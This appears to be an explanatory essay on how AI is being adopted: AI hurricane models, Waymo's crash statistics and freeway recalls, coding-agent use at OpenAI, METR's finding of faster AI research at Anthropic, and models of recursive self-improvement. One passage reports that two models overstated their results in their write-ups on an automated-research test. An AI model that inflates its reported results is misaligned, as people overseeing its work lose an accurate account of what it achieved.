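Office workers can usually catch a model's bad draft before it does harm. A wrong hurricane forecast can leave people in a storm's path, and a driverless car can kill someone within seconds of a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in such safety-critical uses. Driverless cars have spread slowly, as they predict. Google began developing them in 2009, and its sister company Waymo now runs them in about 15 American cities. But hurricane forecasters adopted AI quickly. The US National Hurricane Center started using a model from Google DeepMind in the same month that Google announced it.

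### A hurricane model with a ready-made test

Google DeepMind announced the model in June 2025. The Hurricane Center has used AI models since that month, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Nature published the research 14 months later, in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) said that the company was also releasing the model openly and that its forecasts could give an extra day of warning. On average, its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

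*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) notes that new forecasting models usually take years to refine. This one was among the best at predicting storms' paths and strength by the end of its first Atlantic season. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it predicted paths better than the center's official forecasts at most ranges in both 2025 and 2026. Up to 6 September 2026, its average path error five days ahead was as much as 30% smaller than that of the official forecasts, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones.

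A former branch chief at the center, not Google, calculated the 2026 scores. The scores cover the Atlantic and much of the Pacific, but the September figures include only weaker Atlantic storms because the year's first Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, didn't form until October. Google's model also did well on Isaias. It correctly predicted from the start that the hurricane would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially forecast a track towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the averages from two seasons.

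The model could enter service quickly because forecasters already had a way to score it, by measuring the distance between where a forecast put the storm and where the storm went. If official forecasts miss by 200 nautical miles on average and a model misses by 140, the model's error is 30% smaller. Every forecast can be scored this way, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A ten-day storm with a new forecast every six hours gives about 40 forecasts, and roughly 20 of them can be scored five days out, while the storm still exists. Successive forecasts tend to share the same mistake, so those 20 provide less evidence than 20 separate tests would, but a season is enough to expose a bad model.

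The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but Lowry called its forecasts of strength "absolutely atrocious", worse than a guess from historical averages. In August 2026 its developers tested a correction on the 2025 storms, so they didn't have to wait for new ones. It cut the error in strength forecasts to a third of what it had been. The correction did not yet cover the sets of forecasts that professionals prefer.

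Human forecasters also stayed in charge. They already compared many models and could ignore a new one when it looked wrong. Forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September, show why they might. Google's model had the smallest errors, but at first its predictions changed far more from one to the next than the official ones did. The center knowingly gives up some accuracy by changing its forecasts gradually, because officials have to order evacuations based on them. So human control probably accounts for part of the 30% gap, and people who relied on the official forecast got only part of the model's benefit.

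### From 2009 to half a million rides a week

Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Waymo, so a difference in money or talent probably doesn't explain why the cars took so much longer. The early dates below come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The ride counts for 2023 and 2025 come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the latest count comes from Fortune.

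| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts its self-driving car project |
| 2015 | 1.3 million test miles, almost always with a trained operator in the car |
| 2020 | Public driverless rides in Phoenix |
| 2022 to 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles, then Austin |
| February 2023 | Waymo publishes results from its first million driverless miles |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week |
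| June 2026 | 271 million driverless miles |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week |

The cars took 11 years to go from the first tests to a public service without drivers. Rides grew 25-fold in the two years to April 2025, and eWeek wrote that they could reach a million a week by early 2026 if that rate continued. Instead, they roughly doubled in the next 19 months.

A forecaster has hours to review a model's output, but a car must brake too quickly for anyone to review the decision first. Waymo's early test operators could overrule the car, as a forecaster can overrule a model, but Waymo had to remove them before it had a driverless taxi. Its cars can still request information from remote staff in unusual situations, though they drive themselves.

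### What 271 million miles show

In the version of its published safety analysis that runs to June 2026, Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles in five areas. It counted its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. It calculated the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

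| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row means that the driverless cars had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes, perhaps because even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

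Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The weakest number is probably the human rate. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumed that 32% of human injury crashes were missing from the records. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human rate also includes crashes by drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars.

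The IIHS study gives some independent support. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result for all crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's claim about injuries therefore looks sound for city streets. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles for a comparison.

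### Why deaths take so long to count

Injury crashes are common enough that Waymo's cars have had about 180. Deaths are much rarer. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that their death rate was lower.

Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *r*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To rule out a rate as high as *r* with 95% confidence, the cars must drive so far without a death that a fleet with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

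e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles without a death, the highest plausible death rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Setting this equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and at that pace would cover it in about 16 months.

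Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but under the calculation that distance is enough only if nobody has died, and each death raises the distance needed. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

| Deaths in the test | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
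|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 | 435 million | 20 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 578 million | 26 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 711 million | 32 years | 3.4 years |

The table uses exact probabilities for small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised RAND and two companies for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve.

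Proving that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes years, and far longer if they are only slightly safer. If they had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would need to drive more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take over 50 years at Waymo's pace. If they had 80% fewer, about 580 million miles would usually be enough, because the cars would probably have no more than two deaths in that distance. Waymo could reach that total around the end of 2027.

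Miles driven by one version of the software are weaker evidence about the next. At 4 million miles a week, a version in use for four months would cover about 70 million miles, a quarter of what it would need even with no deaths. Waymo pools the results of all its versions, which is reasonable if each is at least as safe as the last. A company that replaced its whole driving system every few months, as AI developers replace their language models, would have a much weaker case for pooling.

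### Closed lanes in California

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three cars entering roadworks on Highway 101 and another trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too. The company says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

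Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its cars. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect, which the company can often fix with a software update. One fault was in how the cars responded to police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had a fix for it in place by 6 November, before the recall. The other fault, in how the cars handled closed freeway lanes, still had no fix on 30 November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

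It was also the second attempt. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after some drove past ramp closures into construction zones. NHTSA is investigating whether a 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the company had installed it.

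Sending an update to 4,488 cars can take days, but confirming that it works takes longer. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about one every 3.6 days. If the cars went back to the same amount of freeway driving, then by the same arithmetic, 11 days without an incident would be enough to show that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen by nine-tenths would take 109 such days, and more if incidents come in clusters, as they did on 9 November. Waymo can't start that count in California because the restriction also applies to its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

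California could act quickly because near misses are much more common than deaths, and a few weeks of them can be enough to reveal a dangerous fault in a car. Showing that a car has no such fault takes a great deal of uneventful driving. Waymo's 82% figure couldn't establish that, because none of the miles behind it were on freeways.

### What a better model would speed up

A better driving model would remove some of these delays. It would recognise a closed ramp, interpret a police officer's hand signals and need less help from remote staff. It could probably also work with less detailed maps, so Waymo could prepare a new city sooner. The company currently runs trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in stages. A model that handled unfamiliar streets well would get through those stages with fewer unexpected problems.

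More rides still require more cars. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 110 per car, so ten times as many would take a fleet of roughly 45,000, each car needing sensors and somewhere to charge. If the June recall also covered the whole fleet, the fleet grew by about 15% in five months. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 4 million miles a week account for about one mile in every 14,000.

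Public trust seems to depend only weakly on average crash rates. Turnbull (2026) called driverless vehicles "unnerving" in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, a newspaper column about Waymo's favourable safety figures. A video of one car trying to get round the police spread widely in November, and a safety table is unlikely to reach as many people. A model that made fewer noticeable mistakes would help, but people may still want to see several uneventful years before they trust the cars.

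Simulation can replace some of the driving. A computer can run a dangerous scene thousands of times overnight, with small changes each time. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These replays give Waymo evidence about deaths that it can't yet get from its own driving.

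They are also all crashes that human drivers had, so replaying them can't reveal mistakes that humans rarely make, such as treating a closed lane as open. Engineers can add closed lanes to the simulator once they know about the problem, and a more capable AI could invent many other strange scenes. But engineers would still need real driving to learn how often such scenes occur and whether simulated cars and people behave as they do on the road. Simulation therefore helps much more with fixing known faults than with showing that no serious ones remain. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty even with better testing methods.

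They recommended pilot services and rules that change as evidence arrives, which is roughly how California has treated Waymo. Waiting for complete proof can also mean more injuries, since Waymo estimates that at its current scale it prevents a serious-injury crash about every eight days. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, by Kalra and Groves (2017), raises the possibility of accepting small risks early for larger gains later, as the cars learn. Accepting those risks is easier to defend for a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than for one barely better than a human driver, and it depends on regulators noticing quickly if the cars get worse.

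American regulators are poorly equipped to measure the safety of driverless cars. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for its competitors, and it warned that the current system can't monitor a large expansion. Mandatory mileage reports would let regulators measure the other companies' safety without waiting for better AI.

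## OpenAI's research staff in 2026: faster coding, slower experiments

An AI developer's researchers can try their company's latest model without a regulator's approval or a new supplier contract, often weeks before the public can. They know the model's weaknesses and do most of their work on computers. If the model speeds up their work, the next one may arrive sooner.

In September 2026 OpenAI published what Fortune (2026) called "an unusually granular picture" of its researchers' work. They were writing code faster and running more experiments than ever. It is harder to tell whether they were also making discoveries faster, because experiments still take time to run once the code is written.

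### Dollars, agent hours and experiments

OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Emberson estimated the recent growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

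The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. The figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if the agents do no more work.

OpenAI also added up the hours that agents ran and divided by eight to get "agent-workdays". Before June, the total was smaller than the staff's own working time. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours. One agent running around the clock for each person at work would account for 24 of those hours. The count includes subagents, which other agents start to handle part of a job. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that runs all night and solves the problem, and a slow model adds more than a fast one doing the same job.

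In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But the company's compute had also grown significantly, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure how many experiments were worth running.

OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and excluded uncertain cases. The success rate generally rose between January and July, for both easy and difficult tasks. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

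OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without help.

| Estimated time for a human | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that takes six hours by hand, spends an hour on instructions and checking, and has to redo the whole task if the agent fails. At March's success rate, the researcher would spend 6.2 hours on average, slightly more than without the agent. At October's rate, the average would be 4.9 hours, a saving of nearly a fifth. The real saving is probably larger, because a researcher can often fix a failing attempt partway through and can learn which tasks to do by hand.

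Agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to the September report, agents used very few of their tokens for high-level planning. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

The September report also describes office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI calls this anecdotal, but it suggests that agents were answering questions that researchers used to take to colleagues. Though a smaller change than the growth in token counts, it may be better evidence that the agents' help was useful.

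### Why an experiment takes days

In a typical experiment, a researcher trains a model with one change and compares it with a model trained without it. An agent can write the code in minutes, but the wait for results then depends on several things.

The first wait is often for chips. If jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run one at a time, then

average wait = average job length × *u* / (1 − *u*)

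where *u* is the share of the time that the chips are busy. Suppose the average job takes a day. If the chips are busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four days. If researchers submit enough extra jobs to keep them busy 95% of the time, they complete 19% more experiments but wait 19 days for each to start. A real laboratory runs many jobs at once and lets urgent ones jump the queue, so its waits are shorter, but they also climb steeply as spare capacity runs out. Researchers can therefore run a record number of experiments while waiting longer for each result.

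Much of a training run has to happen in order, because training adjusts the model's weights repeatedly and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. A run with 100,000 adjustments of four seconds each takes 4.6 days. More chips can shorten each adjustment by sharing the calculation, but they spend more time exchanging results, and eventually adding chips hardly helps.

Reinforcement learning adds another delay, because the model has to attempt a task before the training program can reward it. If each attempt took 40 minutes, as Astra's computer-use tasks do, 300 successive rounds would take more than eight days, even if each round ran thousands of attempts in parallel. Developers can overlap the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

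A run also has to be long enough, or repeated often enough, to give a reliable result. Two runs of the same program can get different scores because they start from different random numbers. If scores typically vary by 2 points (the standard deviation) and a new method adds 1 point, a researcher needs about 63 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. All 126 can run at once if there are enough chips. Stopping runs early saves compute but can favour a method that learns quickly at first and ends up worse.

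Researchers save time by testing ideas on small models, but some ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed to train a small model by 20%, and the saving halves each time the training run gets ten times larger. For a run a thousand times larger, the saving is 2.5%, which may not be worth the risk of changing an expensive run. A careful team therefore tests a promising idea at several sizes, and the largest tests are the slowest and most expensive.

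Better judgement can make some of these tests unnecessary, so the waiting time depends partly on the chips and partly on how well people or models choose what to run.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Experiments compete for chips with the final training runs that produce new models. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and other development work, including training runs for models that were never released.

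The figures are two years old and cover one company, and the split may have changed as reinforcement learning grew. If it still roughly holds, experiments take more than half of a laboratory's research compute, and choosing them well enough to get the same answers from half as many would free more than a quarter of that compute for other work.

A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. Sceptics add that the leading laboratories already use their chips day and night. They argue that if a shortage of engineers had been holding research back, these companies could have hired more, so a vast supply of AI engineers should make little difference.

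This argument is only partly convincing. Good engineers are scarce, new ones take months to become useful, and a large team spends much of its time coordinating. Agents can also make better use of the same chips by finding a bug before a run begins or detecting overnight that a run has gone wrong. Monitoring is one of the jobs OpenAI's agents do best.

### A research cycle with coding ten times faster

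The table gives invented but plausible times for one experiment as it moves through a research team. It assumes AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster and changes nothing else.

| Stage | Without AI (days) | With AI (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 2 | 2 |
| Writing and testing the code | 6 | 0.6 |
| Waiting for chips | 2 | 2 |
| Running the experiment | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing the result | 3 | 0.3 |
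| Total | 20 | 11.9 |

By Amdahl's law, the cycle becomes about 1.7 times as fast. A project that needs ten such experiments, each depending on the last, takes 119 days instead of 200.

The gain depends heavily on how long experiments wait for chips and how long they run. If researchers submit so many more experiments that the queue grows from two days to six, the cycle takes 15.9 days and is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If agents instead recognise failing runs early and cut the average run from seven days to three, with the queue unchanged, the cycle takes 7.9 days and is 2.5 times as fast.

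AI can increase the number of experiments by more than it shortens each one. A researcher without AI spends 11 working days on each experiment and could start another while the first runs. With AI, the researcher spends 2.9 days on each and could handle nearly four times as many. The team would need nearly four times the chips to run them at the same size, and each experiment would still take almost 12 days from start to finish. OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher is what one would expect from faster coding and more compute, even if the time from idea to result has fallen much less.

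Doubling the speed of this cycle would require people to do their 11 days of work, including deciding, in one day, or eleven times as fast. Estimates of the equivalent figure for AI progress as a whole vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about fortyfold. The post's author puts it at around fivefold if people's work gets faster at every step, and thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around eightfold. Depending on which estimate is right, today's agents may be fairly close to doubling the pace of progress or a long way off.

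People's impressions of their own speed are not enough to show how much AI speeds up research. In METR's May survey, technical workers typically said that AI had made them three times as fast, but they reported a much smaller gain in the value of their work.

### Tests of automated research

Epoch AI ran a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

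Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem, even though they already had information about the human method. Such tests are harder to use for tracking progress once researchers publish a method, because later models can learn it from their training data and a good score may reflect memory rather than invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on each question rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study came from CRUX, a Princeton project that tests AI systems, and its coauthors recorded their predictions before the agents began.

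Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own question harshly. Supporting software can also make a model look less capable than it is. MINT Research describes a reasoning test on which GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed its older actions instead of deleting them. The second set-up in Kirgis and colleagues' study makes this a less likely explanation for the failures there, but doesn't rule it out.

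Models do much better when a task has a clear goal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 20 November 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's new and harder tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

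METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and on optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster. The models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But the measurements are becoming less certain as the models improve. In June, METR (2026) warned that its time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on judgement calls in its analysis.

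A model can try hundreds of versions of a program and keep the fastest, but no score identifies the best research question at the start of a project. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three or four days of any researcher's work. The evidence fits an AI system that is excellent at carrying out a well-defined experiment and much weaker at deciding which one to do. OpenAI described its systems similarly in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

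Such an intern can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgement. None of these tests measured how much a laboratory gains when good researchers direct the agents and discard their bad ideas.

### Two years of progress in one

METR tried to measure that combined effect at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, compute, headcount and AI use. The estimates below, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), compare progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

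| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI assistance now adds about 0.7 times the old rate of progress, and other causes add about 0.2 times.

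Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens for the work. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

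The lower figure for all developers is a reason for caution. METR suggests that the index may underrate Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Epoch AI's scores for public models also showed little acceleration up to the spring. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, about 21 points more than o1-mini, a model from September 2024. That is about 13 points a year, close to the steady 14 that Epoch AI had measured since o1-mini came out. Both rates exclude unreleased models, some of which METR included.

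The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, when coding agents were far weaker than they are now. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A large human discovery can therefore look much like an acceleration caused by AI, and METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the one in late 2025.

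Progress may also be less general than benchmarks suggest. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields because a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may be slower. METR likewise limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

The figures may also be too low. METR (2026) pointed out in July that capability scores lag behind research, because an improvement shows up only when a model contains it. Even measured by hours worked, OpenAI's agents did not surpass its staff until June. A method the agents helped develop in August might not reach a finished model until winter, so the scores available in October would miss much of the effect of the summer's work.

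Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

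The main estimate, 1.9, is so close to the threshold that METR's data can't show whether Anthropic is above or below it. The evidence that research has accelerated at all is stronger, because the main interval starts well above 1 and even the estimate for all developers is 1.4. AI activity in research has grown much faster than the rate at which models improve. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure for September, and OpenAI's agent hours more than tripled relative to its staff's working time in less than three months.

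At 1.9 times the old rate, research that used to take a year would take a little over six months, so people would get better models sooner. If the company still spent five weeks on testing and safeguards before release, their share of the total time would rise from about 9% to 15%.

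## The case for near-instant self-improvement, and the limits inside it

An AI company that doubles its pace of research and stays at that pace will develop better models twice as fast. Some people expect a much larger speedup if AI does the research, because each new model should speed up the work on the next. The time between models could then shrink from months to days, and several generations of AI could arrive while a hospital was still testing a model it had just bought.

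### From ultraintelligent machines to a toy model

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design one better than itself, and Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for this process, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026).

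In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks, because an AI that improved its own design would also get better at improving it. Hanson replied that innovation has nearly always come from many small advances, spread across many firms that copy from and trade with one another. He also thought growth might one day speed up drastically, but he expected this to happen across the whole economy.

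No AI could do research at the time, so the two had little to measure and argued largely from evolution and economic history. The range of predictions stayed very wide. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's 2013 view that an intelligence explosion might last "months or years, or days or seconds".

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the argument in a form researchers could try to measure. They assume that AI can do every job in AI research and that the developer gets no more chips after that point. The chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the research workforce would suddenly become very large. But the first such AI might take thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which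 case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. More efficient software would soon raise that number.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly the good ideas run out. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, a laboratory has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they last three months and four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed keeps growing by half each time, the second doubling lasts a month and a half and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

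| Papers needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as many as the last | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months | 0.6 |
| Twice as many | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1 |
| One and a half times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months | 1.7 |

The return to research is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates only if the return is above 1. In the bottom row, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. Real software must have limits, so the acceleration would eventually end, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

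Software can still improve a great deal within a year if the return is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in ten months before progress becomes slow. With a return of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### What past research has returned

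Researchers can estimate the return from past data by comparing growth in research with improvement in software. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

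Besides making AI more efficient, researchers find better post-training methods and build models that can do new things. Eth and Davidson therefore raise their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in the past had more chips to experiment with every year. Since 1 is near the middle of the final range, the historical evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

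Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make a much larger deduction for chips. They use growth rates from AI laboratories, where software efficiency roughly tripled each year while the number of researchers grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold. Dividing the growth in software by the growth in researchers gives a return of about 1.3. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of the improvement in software, most of that improvement would disappear once the supply of chips stopped growing. They estimate that this cuts the return about threefold, to below 1, which would mean that automating research produces a burst of progress that then fades.

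Proposed experiments to settle the matter include giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of compute. A laboratory could run such a trial now, though it would be expensive.

### The compute objection as a formula

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labour, whether by people or by AI. The number *a* sets the weight given to compute, and *r* sets how easily labour can replace it. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − *r*).

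When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term, so Y can't exceed a^(1/r) × K however much labour is added. Suppose a is 0.5 and the laboratory starts with K and L both equal to 1, so Y is also 1. At r = −0.5, the cap is 0.5^(−2), or four times the starting pace. The table shows the pace that different amounts of labour would produce with the same chips.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
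|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No cap |

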